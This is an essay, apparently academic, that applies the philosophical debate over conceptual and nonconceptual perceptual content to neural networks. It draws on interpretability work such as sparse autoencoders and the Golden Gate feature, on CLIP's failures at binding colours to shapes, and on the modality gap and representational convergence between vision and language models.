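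Suppose a network encodes the numbers 1 to 4 as vectors along a line, and its next layer has four detectors, each responding to exactly one of the vectors. The network would work just as well if we shuffled the vectors and adjusted the detectors to match. Mallory would say that the encoding is analog but that its order represents nothing. For Maley, the encoding is both analog and structural if it is a representation at all, which he says his definition doesn't settle. An order-preserving map is only a candidate representation, and we need independent evidence about causes and effects to show that it is one.

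They agree that geometry alone is not enough. Part of their dispute is about where to put the requirement of use, but the example shows a further difference. The four vectors can qualify as representations because the network uses each of them to identify a number, even though it doesn't use their order. Maley's account classifies the whole arrangement as structural, whereas Mallory's lets us consider each relation separately.

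Mallory's question is more useful for the content view. A state's content determines when the state is accurate, and having 2 and 3 in the wrong order on the line could not cause the four-detector network to make any errors. The order therefore seems to add nothing to the content. The same may be true of the clear number line in Llama's later layers, at least when the model is comparing quantities. The model might use that line for something else, such as predicting which number comes next in a text.

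## The opposing view: networks' representations as concepts

Conceptualists hold that someone who sees that a chip is red uses the same concepts in seeing it as she would in judging it to be red. Machine-learning researchers often say something similar about networks, for instance that a layer contains the concept of red or of a bridge. Their reasons are quite different from the philosophers', and they don't always mean the same thing by "concept".

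### Reasons for belief

John McDowell, in *Mind and World* (1994), and Bill Brewer, in *Perception and Reason* (1999), argue that perceptions have conceptual content. In their view, perceptions give people reasons for what they believe about their surroundings, and only a state with conceptual content can be a person's reason for a belief.

The middle step is the controversial one. McDowell defends it by arguing that a perception without conceptual content might still cause the observer to believe that the chip is red, as a blow to the head might, but wouldn't justify her belief. We just couldn't blame her for holding it. Brewer argues that giving someone's reason means stating something that supports her conclusion from her own point of view. She must therefore grasp what we state, which requires concepts.

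Suppose a vision-language model receives the photograph of red27 and answers "red". If the model has beliefs and holds them for reasons, the argument implies that a state with conceptual content supplies the reason. That state could come later than the encoder's output, somewhere in the language model's layers. McDowell accepts that the visual system contains states that merely cause perceptions, and he could say the same of the encoder's vectors.

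Asking the model why it answered "red" won't show which state this is, because the model can write a plausible reason whatever produced the answer. Editing the image vectors would be more informative. If an edit that changes the answer to "blue" also changes the stated reason, then both depend on the vectors. That dependence might still be merely causal, which for McDowell is not enough to make the vectors a reason for the answer.

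Nonconceptualists reject the middle step. In every layout that fits the observer's scenario, there is a red27 surface in front of her, and any such surface is red. So if her perception is correct, her belief is true, whether or not the perception involves concepts. A conceptualist can answer that this link doesn't give her a reason for her belief unless she appreciates it. Similarly, the axioms of geometry entail theorems that nobody has thought of, and believing the axioms doesn't give anyone a reason she could offer for those theorems.

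Peacocke explains how an observer's nonconceptual experience could give her a reason for a judgement. On his account, part of having the concept of red is being ready to judge "that's red" when an experience has the right nonconceptual content, so having the concept makes the step from seeing to judging rational. She can also ask herself whether a thing's looking *that way* is a good reason to call it red. Heck adds that perception, unlike imagination, presents its content as how things are, which is why it can support a belief. When the observer reflects on her reason, she forms a judgement with conceptual content about how things appear to her, but the appearance itself need not have conceptual content.

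These replies seem to meet Brewer's demand for people. A network that only maps vectors to colour words satisfies half of Peacocke's account, since it reliably outputs "red" for the right inputs, but it has no way to check whether those inputs support the answer.

In 2008, McDowell gave up the claim that perceptual content is propositional, but still called it conceptual because a perceiver could put any part of it into a thought. An encoder's output might meet this condition fairly easily, if the language model could learn to report whatever the vectors represent. But a nonconceptualist could accept much of this weaker claim, because content may differ in kind from a thought's content before someone puts it into a thought.

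### How researchers find a "concept" in a network

Engineers who look for concepts in activations usually look for a direction in activation space. Freiesleben's *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) describes one method for finding such a direction. One collects pictures labelled by whether they show red things, runs them through the network, and fits a flat boundary between the two groups of activations. The direction at right angles to the boundary is the "concept activation vector" for red. One then moves activations along this direction and checks whether the network's predictions change. Using this method, Been Kim and colleagues found that one image classifier relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines.

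The labels are a weak point. If the basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the vector for "basketball" may really be a vector for "orange".

Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain the problem that these networks address, which is that a layer seems to carry more features than it has dimensions. A layer with two dimensions could carry three features along directions 120 degrees apart:

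*a* = (1, 0), *b* = (−0.5, 0.87), *c* = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only *a* is present, the activation is (1, 0), and measuring it along *b* or *c* gives −0.5. Later processing can set negative values to zero, leaving only *a*. If *a* and *b* are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), which measures only 0.5 along each. The scheme therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. Its drawback for researchers is that each number in the activation depends on several features.

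A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It takes an activation *x*, computes a much longer list of strengths *h*, and rebuilds the activation from that list:

*h* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Dh* + *c*

Training adjusts *W*, *D*, *b* and *c* to make this quantity small:

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ Σ*h*ₖ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises using many features at once. Each column of *D* is a direction in the original layer, and *h*ₖ is how strongly feature *k* is present. Researchers name each feature by looking at the inputs that make *h*ₖ large.

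The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Templeton and colleagues (2024) found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz describe three checks on it. The feature responded to mentions of the bridge in different languages and to pictures of it. Its strongest activations occurred only for that bridge, though similar bridges could activate it weakly. When the researchers increased the feature's activation, the model brought the bridge into unrelated answers, such as giving "The Golden Gate Bridge itself" as the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

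Such checks are necessary because the method isn't fully reliable. Beckmann and Queloz note that an autoencoder may split one feature into several, merge features, or pick up statistical artifacts, and that people may misread what a feature responds to.

### Detection, abstraction and recombination

The bridge feature clearly detects a category. It also involves some abstraction, since a sentence in Japanese and a photograph in fog have little in common on the surface. Buckner's *Empiricism without Magic* gives an account of how networks achieve this, based on deep convolutional networks for images. It starts from a puzzle in Locke, who said that the general idea of a triangle must cover triangles of every shape. The puzzle is how anyone could get such an idea from particular triangles whose features conflict.

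Buckner answers that the network converts its input, layer by layer, into formats that tolerate more "nuisance variation", meaning differences that don't matter to the category. Pooling, a common step in these networks, can produce this tolerance. A filter checks for the same edge at several neighbouring positions, and pooling keeps only the strongest response. If the responses are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, and become 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 when the edge moves, the result is 0.9 both times. Vision transformers are designed differently, so this explanation doesn't apply to them step by step.

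Buckner doesn't claim that these networks have concepts in Frege's sense, which different people can share and which have objective standards of correctness. His account also suggests a tradeoff between abstraction and fine detail. The more a layer ignores differences in shade, the better a candidate it is for having the concept of red, but the less it can represent a specific shade such as red27.

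Beckmann and Queloz go further and credit language models with "conceptual understanding", the lowest of three levels, below understanding facts about the world and understanding general principles. They argue that features play the role of concepts because each one brings varied descriptions of one thing under a single representation that the model uses to produce better answers. They also hold that a model learns a distinction only if the distinction helps to predict the next piece of text. Since text rarely mentions exact shades, by this standard a model is much more likely to have a concept of red than of red27.

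The two shades might still differ in how strongly they activate the same feature, say 4.1 for red27 and 4.3 for red29. A nonconceptualist could then argue that the feature would be the network's concept of red but its strength would represent the shade, and that nothing in the thought that the chip is red varies by degree in this way.

Freiesleben is more sceptical. He counts part of a network as representing a concept only if it is active when the concept applies and removing or changing it alters the concept's role in the network's predictions. He accepts that networks probably learn some human concepts, but thinks they also rely on patterns that humans don't use. For example, noise that people can't see may make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

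Freiesleben mainly criticises the idea that single units store concepts. In a well-known study, Bau and colleagues compared the region of a picture where a unit was active with the region where people saw a given thing. They scored each match by dividing the overlap of the two regions by their combined area. The best examples scored about 0.3, which means that two regions of equal size share 46 per cent of their area. But Bau and colleagues counted any score from 0.04 upwards as a match, and at 0.04 two equal regions share less than 8 per cent. Freiesleben adds that up to 37 units in one network matched "airplane", and that removing units usually did little damage in a follow-up study. His criticism largely doesn't apply to the Golden Gate feature, because it is a direction across many of the model's units and changing it has a large effect.

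None of this shows that features recombine as the components of thoughts do, a question Freiesleben sets aside. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, argues that we should also ask what a system can do with its representations. A *content-specific* computation gives good results only because of the particular contents involved. For example, the step from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" is no guide to what to infer from "Polly is a parrot". A *non-content-specific* computation works the same way for any content. For example, the pattern used to infer "Abe flies" from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" also works for robins.

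Shea holds that human concepts take part in both kinds of computation and connect them. Someone can recognise a cat by its shape and texture, which is content-specific, and then reason about cats by general rules. The steps between layers of an image classifier seem mostly content-specific, since a particular pattern of edges leads to a particular shape. For language models, Shea cites other researchers' evidence that some components perform more general operations, such as tracking which words refer to the same thing. If he is right, an encoder's feature for red could detect and abstract without being a concept, but the same feature might become part of one when it is used in a language model's reasoning.

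### Red cube, blue sphere

A basic test of recombination is whether a network can match each colour to the right shape. CLIP has separate encoders for images and text, and it scores a caption by the cosine between the caption's embedding and the image's. For an image of a red cube and a blue sphere, the caption "blue cube and red sphere" has the right words but pairs them wrongly. If a caption's embedding were simply the sum of a part for each word, this caption would have the same embedding as "red cube and blue sphere". For example, if red were 2, blue 3, cube 5 and sphere 7, both captions would total 17.

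Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested this with computer-generated scenes of two objects. The CLEVR scenes contained cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. The PUG:SPAR scenes contained animals, but each animal's colour or texture was correlated with its position, so they also made PUG:SPARE, which removed the correlation. CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and the swapped one.

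They then tested each encoder separately. For each kind of object, they trained one linear probe to predict its colour or texture from the image embedding and another to predict it from the text embedding. These are the results on the test scenes.

| Scenes | CLIP chooses the right caption, % | Probe on image embeddings, % | Probe on text embeddings, % | Right caption after a linear map, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
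| CLEVR | 58 | 96 | 100 | 95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 53 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 50 | 95 | 100 | 94 |

CLIP was close to guessing, although each embedding contained the pairing. The last column shows that a small repair was enough. With the encoders frozen, the researchers multiplied every text embedding by a learned matrix *A* before comparing it with the image:

score = *e*(image) · *A e*(text)

They trained *A* with swapped captions as wrong answers. Its success suggests that both encoders record which colour belongs to which object, but in different directions, so the ordinary comparison does not detect it. The repair helped less on real photographs. In a smaller CLIP model, it raised accuracy on the swapped captions in the SugarCrepe benchmark from 62 to 74 per cent.

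A probe for eight colours would get about 12 per cent by blind guessing, but that is too low a baseline. In CLEVR the two objects have the same colour in one combination out of eight, so a probe that could find only which colours were present would be right about 56 per cent of the time:

1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 ≈ 0.56

Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to report the colours present without linking them to objects. Probes on those encoders scored 66 per cent for images and 85 per cent for text. So some information about which colour goes with which object remains even when training doesn't reward it, but CLIP's embeddings clearly contain more.

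The result was similar when the task was to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. A linear classifier on the image embeddings was right more than 80 per cent of the time with up to 35 objects, while comparing the image with captions did no better than chance.

The test scenes were new combinations of two coloured objects, but each object had already appeared in the training scenes, because a probe for cubes can learn to output "red" only from scenes that contain red cubes. The results therefore don't show that CLIP's encoders can recombine colours and shapes freely.

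Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that CLIP's embedding of a scene is roughly the sum of a part for each object. Subtracting the part for a red cube and adding the part for a blue one gives an embedding that behaves like that of the edited scene. They then trained small networks to predict CLIP's embeddings from a list of the colours and shapes in a scene. They withheld some objects, such as red cubes, from training and tested the networks on scenes made only of those objects. Once training covered more than 30 per cent of the objects, the predicted embeddings indicated the right colours and shapes more than 80 per cent of the time, but for the image encoders they never indicated the right *combinations* more than 20 per cent of the time. CLIP seems to encode each coloured shape in something like its own way, rather than by a general rule,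 although the evidence is indirect because a different predictor might have found such a rule.

The same researchers trained models of this type from scratch, and these did learn a general rule. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy on unseen ones rose from below chance to nearly perfect when training covered 40 per cent of the objects instead of 30. A rule that only adds the parts for colours and shapes couldn't capture which combinations these models represented, but rules that also multiply parts could. The simplest multiplies the parts for each object's own properties. With the numbers above, the products for the red cube and blue sphere add up to 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31, and those for the swapped pair to 3 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 29. The best-fitting rule multiplies the parts for both objects together and uses different numbers for the first and second objects.

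CLIP's failure is therefore not inevitable. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argued that a space like CLIP's can't distinguish such pairings under certain conditions, for instance if changing an object's colour moves its embedding only slightly. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, proved that suitable embeddings exist, so any proof of impossibility needs extra assumptions like these.

Lo also explains why CLIP's training rewards correct pairings so little. Suppose each training example has one wrong caption, and the penalty is log(1 + *e*⁻ᵐ), where *m* is the right caption's lead over the wrong one. A model that ignores pairing gives a swapped caption the same score as the right one, so *m* is 0 and the penalty is log 2, or about 0.69. If a fraction *p* of the wrong captions use the same words as the right one, getting every pairing right can reduce the average penalty by at most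 *p* × 0.69, apart from a small correction. With one such caption in 10,000, the reduction is less than 0.0001.

A vision-language model has another advantage over CLIP's comparison because it usually receives the patch vectors rather than one embedding. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured the difference in the encoder DINOv2, using pictures of 18 coloured shapes. Their probes recovered 92.2 per cent of the information about which objects were present from the patch vectors, but only 48.5 per cent from the class token, the vector that summarises the whole image. They note that the model may not use everything a probe can recover. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) reports some evidence that these encoders represent whether two patches belong to the same object and use this to guide their attention.

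CLIP's image encoder fits the weak version of the generality constraint, since it distinguishes both ways of pairing the colours with the shapes. The strong version explains this pattern by separate abilities that a thinker recombines, and the results with withheld objects count against that explanation for CLIP. The models trained from scratch come closer to the strong version, but even they only match scenes with descriptions, and a map that shows a colour at each place can also distinguish the pairings.

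### What a verdict of "conceptual" would refute

If any direction that detects red things is a concept of red, then a network that represents redness along such a direction has that concept by definition. The state view is then false of that case, but we have learned nothing new about the network. If concepts have to be able to recombine, finding that a model has the concept of red is informative, but the model might still represent a specific shade, red27, without a concept of that shade. Even a concept for every shade wouldn't refute the state view unless the encoder needed those concepts to represent the shades. If CLIP's image embeddings represent red cubes, but CLIP has no reusable concepts of red and cube, then CLIP supports the state view.

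The argument from reasons is a more serious threat to the state view because its conclusion is that perceptions *must* involve concepts. If the argument is sound, no nonconceptual state can serve as a subject's reason. But it doesn't apply to an encoder whose states only cause the states that serve as reasons.

The content view depends little on which concepts a model has. A model could have the concepts of red and cube while its image vectors represented a filled-in space, as Peacocke's scenarios do. A sparse autoencoder is designed to turn every activation into a list, so the fact that its output looks like a list of words, such as "red", "square" and "card", doesn't show that the activation's content is conceptual. Refuting the content view for a given state would require showing that the state follows the same generalisations as thoughts do. For example, the patch vectors might represent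 that the chip is either red or blue without representing which, and the language model might then reason from this as it does from the sentence "The chip is either red or blue". Even that could be true of only part of what a state represents. A layer might represent the Golden Gate Bridge with a concept and the curve of its cables in some other way.

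## Whether the claim about states entails the claim about content

A common argument for nonconceptual content is that the observer of the two chips can see the chip as red27 without having a concept of that shade, so the content of her experience is nonconceptual. Between 2003 and 2006, Byrne, Speaks and Crowther each objected that the premise of this argument is the state view, so if its conclusion is the content view, it needs a further premise to connect the two. The objection matters for networks because showing that an encoder works without concepts is much easier than showing what kind of content its vectors have.

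### What the standard arguments leave out

Speaks applies the objection to Heck's remark about describing how the world looks at one moment: "Surely a thousand words would hardly begin to do the job." If Heck is right, perception has more content than a single thought, but the extra content could be of the same kind. A list of 4,096 sentences about the patches of a photograph has far more content than "the chip is red", but it still consists of sentences. Byrne also rejects the argument from richness and the argument from continuity, which appeals to the perceptions that people share with animals. As Duhau points out, Heck accepted by 2007 that richness doesn't directly settle what kind of content perception has, and offered the argument from maps instead.

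Speaks thinks that the only way to establish a difference in kind is to show that perceptions have Russellian contents, which consist of objects and properties, and to show separately that thoughts have Fregean contents, which consist of ways of thinking of those objects and properties. The observer's perception might have the content ⟨the chip, red27⟩, while her belief would include a way of thinking of the chip, perhaps as the one she bought yesterday. This argument would support the content view, but it doesn't use the fact that she lacks a concept of red27.

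Conceptualists can make the same unsupported inference between claims about states and claims about content, since a content could consist of concepts that the perceiver hasn't mastered. However, van Mazijk (2015) argues in *Do We Have To Choose between Conceptualism and Non-Conceptualism?* that the terms of this debate rest on a misconception of what conceptualists claim.

### Bermúdez's demand for an explanation

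In 2007 Bermúdez replied that the state view can't stand on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his reasoning, which one can set out like this:

1. Believing that the chip is red27 requires a concept of red27, but seeing it as red27 doesn't.
2. Something must explain this difference between beliefs and perceptions.
3. A difference in their kinds of content would explain it.
4. Nothing else explains it as well.
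5. So beliefs and perceptions have different kinds of content.

The encyclopedia entry, which Bermúdez co-wrote, says there is good reason to think that the state view and the content view entail each other. But an argument of this form can show only that the content view is the best available explanation. Entailment requires more, since the content view would have to be true in every possible case where the state view is true.

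Premise 3 is also open to doubt. It is plausible if the contents of beliefs consist of concepts and nobody can believe such a content without mastering those concepts. But suppose that beliefs have Russellian contents. The content ⟨the chip, red27⟩ includes a shade rather than a concept of one, yet believing it still requires a concept, so the requirement can't come from concepts in the content. Sanhueza Rodríguez accordingly replies that the content view may face Bermúdez's question too.

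The usual challenge to premise 4 appeals to functional role, meaning a state's typical causes and its effects. Bermúdez and his co-author reply that this only restates the problem. If the role of belief depends on concepts and the role of perception doesn't, we still want to know why. They also doubt that conscious feel could explain the difference, since it's unclear why a state that has it wouldn't need concepts.

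Sanhueza Rodríguez offers a more informative version, based on David Armstrong's idea that perceptions are the effects of an environment on an organism. The scene in front of the observer determines which perception she has, so her concepts don't need to. Her beliefs don't depend on the scene in the same way, so something else has to determine what they are about, and concepts are a reasonable candidate. He admits that this is only a sketch, and it does more to explain why perception can do without concepts than why belief can't.

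### Does an encoder's wiring answer him?

The explanation can be much more exact for a vision-language model. The encoder finishes before the language model starts, so it can't require concepts that depend on the language model. The encoder's training objective explains why the patch vectors nevertheless carry useful information about the scene. DINOv2, for example, was trained without captions, so words did not affect its weights.

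This adds to the claim that the encoder works without concepts, because it identifies the feature of the system that makes the claim true and lets us predict what would happen if that feature changed. Suppose engineers added a connection that fed the question back into the encoder, so that asking "Is the chip red?" altered the patch vectors. The vectors would then depend on the language model, but we would have no reason to think that their content had changed from a scenario into a thought. So premise 4 is false for encoders.

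However, Bermúdez asked about a contrast, and the wiring explains only one side of it. It doesn't explain why a state deep in the language model that represents that the chip is red should need concepts. The state's location isn't the reason, since a layer of a language model could also contain states that need no concepts. A better explanation appeals to structure. We count the state as a thought about redness only if its component for red also works in other thoughts, such as the thought that the door is red. Bermúdez could accept this explanation and add, as in Heck's argument from maps, that a difference in structure brings a difference in content. His opponents would say that the structure belongs to the vehicle rather than the content.

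So the wiring is an answer to Bermúdez about the encoder, but not about the whole model. It also doesn't establish that the encoder's content is the same kind as a thought's, because it explains the encoder's independence equally well whether the patch vectors have scenario content or the content ⟨the chip, red27⟩. The content would be nonconceptual by Raftopoulos's criterion of insulation from other knowledge, but Toribio's *Nonconceptualism and the Cognitive Impenetrability of Early Vision* argues against that criterion.

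### Contents as the subject apprehends them

In 2008 Toribio argued for an entailment more directly:

1. A correct statement of a state's content must capture how the subject apprehends the world.
2. How a subject apprehends the world depends on its cognitive capacities.
3. A subject that lacks certain concepts doesn't apprehend the world by means of them.
4. So if a subject can be in a state without those concepts, the state's content isn't conceptual.

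The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which Toribio supports with cases of mistaken identity. De Sá Pereira illustrates them with Tybalt, who believes that Romeo loves Juliet but not that the son of Montague does, because he doesn't know that Romeo is the son of Montague. A Russellian content would contain the same man in both cases, so it couldn't explain why Tybalt accepts one claim and rejects the other. Something similar can happen in perception when someone sees an object both directly and in a mirror and takes it for two.

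In a 2011 paper that de Sá Pereira discusses, Duhau replies that the difference can lie in the representations rather than their content. Following Fodor, she suggests that Tybalt has two mental symbols for one man and hasn't linked them. The two beliefs then have the kind of content the state view allows, and the unlinked symbols explain his behaviour.

De Sá Pereira objects that Tybalt has no conscious access to the form of his mental symbols, so their form can't explain why the situation seems to him as it does. This is a reasonable objection about people, but it has much less force for networks. Suppose a model receives two photographs of the same chip, one taken in daylight and one under a lamp, and outputs that there are two chips. The patch vectors for the photographs differ, later layers compare them, and the result falls on the wrong side of a decision boundary. We can explain the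 mistake this way without assuming that anything seems a certain way to the model.

That also makes it hard to apply Toribio's first premise to an encoder. If an encoder doesn't apprehend the world in any way, a statement of its content has nothing to capture, and the argument doesn't apply. Stalnaker's followers object more generally that a statement of content doesn't have to reflect how a believer thinks of things. Anyone who accepts the first premise needs fairly little further argument to get from the state view to the content view, but the two sides disagree mostly about that premise.

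De Sá Pereira's solution is to deny that any state has a single true content. He borrows John Perry's idea that we classify mental states by propositions much as we classify bodies by their weight in pounds. On his view, we should use contents that consist of ways of representing things when we explain mistakes about identity, and the content view then holds. Explaining cooperation over a shared object instead calls for Russellian or possible-worlds contents, in which case only the state view holds. If he is right, the state view entails the content view only for some explanatory purposes.

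### From exercising concepts to a kind of content

Schmidt, who defines the state view by the exercise of concepts, thinks that this version does lead to the content view. *Yes, We Can* gives a short form of her argument:

1. We should ascribe contents that fit which beliefs a subject's states justify and how the world appears to her.
2. When a state involves exercising concepts, which beliefs it justifies depends on which concepts she exercises and how she combines them.
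3. So such a state has a Fregean content, divided as finely as her concepts are.
4. When a state doesn't involve exercising the relevant concepts, its content should follow how the scene appears to her, and scenarios capture this best.
5. So conceptual states have conceptual contents, and nonconceptual states have nonconceptual ones.

Schmidt supports the second premise with an example about Spider-Man. Mary Jane believes that her neighbour is Peter Parker and that Spider-Man is a superhero, but she doesn't know that Peter Parker is Spider-Man. A Russellian theory gives "Peter Parker" and "Spider-Man" the same content, so it wrongly suggests that she is justified in concluding that her neighbour is a superhero.

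The fourth premise is weaker. If an experience doesn't involve exercising concepts, we have one less reason to give it a Fregean content, but that isn't a reason against doing so. The positive case rests on how things look, especially that an observer seems to be in the middle of the scene she sees. Speaks could reply that a long Russellian proposition about surfaces, distances and directions would capture this too.

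Both considerations are hard to apply to a network. Nobody knows whether there is any way the chip looks to an encoder, and an encoder has no beliefs to justify. This isn't an objection to Schmidt's argument, which he presents as one about conscious perception. But we can't use the argument to infer that the encoder has scenario content from the premise that it exercises no concepts.

### From structure to a kind of content

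In 2011 Toribio defended a step that doesn't depend on consciousness, from the structure of a representation to the kind of content it has:

1. We ascribe contents to states in order to explain what subjects intentionally do.
2. In the case of thought, the structure that explains recombination is a good guide to the kind of content.
3. So structure should be a good guide in the case of perception too.
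4. Perceptions have an iconic structure, which thoughts lack.
5. So perceptions have a different kind of content.

Toribio argues that both sides already accept the second premise. Heck and Fodor disagree about what concepts are, but both call the content of thoughts conceptual because thoughts are structured so that their parts can recombine. It would be inconsistent to accept this inference for thoughts but object that it confuses vehicle with content when applied to perception. Toribio calls that objection the "state / content error error".

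This seems right, but it isn't an argument from the state view, because premise 4 concerns the structure of perceptions, not the concepts a perceiver needs. One could find out that patch vectors have an iconic structure without knowing whether the model has any concepts. Toribio also has an argument that does start from the state view. If concepts are abilities, and having a conceptual content just is exercising those abilities, then a subject without them can't be in a state with that content. The entailment holds on this account of concepts, but it fails if contents are abstract objects that a subject can represent without mastering, as defenders of the mixed positions usually suppose.

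Another difficulty is deciding whose content it is. In the Titchener illusion, a disc surrounded by small circles looks larger than a disc of the same size surrounded by large ones. When Aglioti and colleagues (1995) had people pick up such discs, their grip matched the true size. Some philosophers conclude that the information guiding the hand isn't part of how the disc looks to the person. Toribio answers that we want to explain why the person reaches for that disc, not the exact spacing of her fingers, and that experience does guide her choice of disc. An encoder might likewise pass on information that influences a model's output even though the model can't report it. We might explain the output by the structure of that information, but this wouldn't make the information part of what the model as a whole represents.

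### Training pictures and captions together

All four arguments would be easier to judge if we could compare a state that needs no concepts with one that does and check whether their contents are the same. CLIP looks promising because it puts pictures and sentences into one space. Its training takes a batch of pictures with their captions, computes the cosine *a*ᵢⱼ between picture *i* and caption *j*, and turns the cosines into a probability that picture *i* goes with its own caption. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, write it as

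*P*ᵢ = exp(*a*ᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*a*ᵢⱼ / τ)

The loss is the average of −log *P*ᵢ. Training computes a second loss the same way, from captions to pictures, and minimises the mean of the two. A low temperature, τ, exaggerates small differences between cosines. In CLIP, τ starts at 0.07 and falls to 0.01 during training.

Suppose a batch contains only two pairs: a photograph of a red chip with the caption "a red chip", and a photograph of a blue mug with the caption "a blue mug". Here are two ways the encoders might place them.

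| | Pictures and captions apart | Pictures and captions together |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the chip | (0.71, 0, 0.71) | (1, 0, 0) |
| "A red chip" | (0.71, 0, −0.71) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Photograph of the mug | (0, 0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1, 0) |
| "A blue mug" | (0, 0.71, −0.71) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Cosine of a photograph with its own caption | 0 | 1 |
| Cosine of a photograph with the other caption | −0.5 | 0 |
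| Cosine of the two photographs | 0.5 | 0 |
| Loss at τ = 1 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Loss at τ = 0.01 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

In the first arrangement, the photograph of the chip is closer to the photograph of the mug than to its own caption. At a temperature of 0.01, this adds almost nothing to the loss, which depends only on whether a photograph is closer to its own caption than to *other captions*. "Near" in CLIP's space therefore means nearer than the alternatives in training.

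Two embeddings can be near each other in this sense without having the same content. Photographs of red27 and red29 should both be near the caption "a red chip", but if their embeddings represent the exact shades, each is accurate in fewer circumstances than the caption is. Since CLIP often fails to distinguish captions that differ only in which of two objects has which colour, an image can also be almost equally near to two captions that can't both be true of it.

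### The gap between pictures and words

In trained models of this type, the embeddings of pictures and captions occupy separate regions. Liang and colleagues described this "modality gap" in 2022. They found that the embeddings of a network with random weights already lie in a narrow cone, that two such networks have different cones, and that training doesn't bring the cones together. A nonconceptualist might take the gap as evidence that pictures and words have different kinds of content.

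Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several later proposals, including the loss, mismatched pairs, the temperature, too little training, and an imbalance between the information in pictures and in captions. Only the last concerns the information the two inputs carry about the world.

Mager and colleagues removed the difference between pictures and words by training two encoders on images alone. They made two altered versions of each image of a handwritten digit, for example by rotating it, cropping it or adding noise, and gave one version to each encoder. The encoders had the same design and starting weights, and their embeddings overlapped at first. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings separated almost as soon as training began. Mager and colleagues explain that the loss pushes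 each embedding away from non-matching embeddings, all of which come from the other encoder, so moving the two sets apart can reduce the loss. When they also included non-matching embeddings from the same encoder, the gap shrank, and for CLIP this change improved image classification on all the benchmarks they tried.

A gap between image and text embeddings is poor evidence that they have different kinds of content, since two encoders for handwritten digits can also produce a gap and nobody would say that about them. The gap may only show which encoder a vector came from. But independent encoders can't be the whole cause. *CAFe* (2025) reports a gap in LLaVA-OV, a single model that produces both image and text embeddings, and reports that further training removed it.

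Closing the gap wouldn't show that the contents are the same either. If content depends partly on use, the gap's effects matter, and they vary. According to a summary in *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), closing the gap particularly helps models find the right picture for a text, while image classification depends more on how evenly the embeddings are spread. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* notes that narrowing the gap after training has sometimes made performance worse. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the gap has no single consequence across tasks. In the two-pair example, the gap doesn't affect the choice between the two captions, but it would spoil a search through pictures and captions together.

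### Do vision and language models converge?

Models that nobody trained to agree provide a stronger case for shared content. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that as models improve, they converge on a shared representation of the world, whatever kind of data they learned from (the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis"). One can test this by giving photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model, and checking whether items close together in one model's space are also close together in the other's. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the two kinds of model agree even on subtle distinctions that match human judgements.

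Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Separately trained vision and language models can even agree more closely than models trained to align pictures with text, but they agree much less than two vision models or two language models do. This is roughly what one would expect if pictures and captions share some content and each also has some of its own.

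The scores need to be compared with a baseline from untrained models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with one another and found that trained models scored 0.612 and untrained ones 0.864, where 1 is a perfect match. Untrained models have learned nothing about the world, so much of their similarity must come from their common design. Herbst and colleagues likewise warn that the depth and width of models can distort such measures.

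Even a perfect match of structure wouldn't settle what a state means. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this point with the problem of whether a frog's state means "fly" or "fly or bee". If two frogs had exactly the same neural structure, we still couldn't tell from the match which of these their states meant.

Evidence about what the vectors do is more useful. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes a way to find, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the vector that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later. The sets of vectors in vision and language models mostly match after a rotation. In the most interesting test, the researchers took a word's vector from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the patch vectors in a vision-language model. The vision-language model then reported a different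 object in the picture, but only in the region where they had added the vector.

This suggests that a purely textual model can also supply part of what a patch vector contributes to the answer, namely which kind of object is there. The object's location comes from the patch. If the language model's state has conceptual content, and the patch vector represents the same content without needing any concepts, then the state view is true and the content view is false, at least for that part of the content. The experiment doesn't settle this, because the patch vectors may already have passed through layers of the language model that use its concepts. The method also finds directions by their effect on words. It could find one for "red", but no ordinary word marks the difference between red27 and red29, so two models could match perfectly on this test and still represent the shades differently.

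## Fineness of grain: shades, names and continuous activations

The two chips belong to the best-known argument for nonconceptual content, which grew out of Evans's doubt that people have a colour concept for every shade they can tell apart. For the observer, it goes like this:

1. She sees the first chip as red27, and sees red29 as a slightly different shade.
2. Stating exactly what she sees requires a concept of red27.
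3. She has no concept of red27.
4. So she can be in a state with a certain content without having the concepts needed to specify it.
5. If she can be in a state without those concepts, its content is of a different kind from a thought's.
6. So her perception has a different kind of content from a thought.

Step 4 is the state view, and it follows from the first three steps. The content view also depends on step 5, which fineness of grain does not support. Byrne, Speaks and Crowther pointed out this gap.

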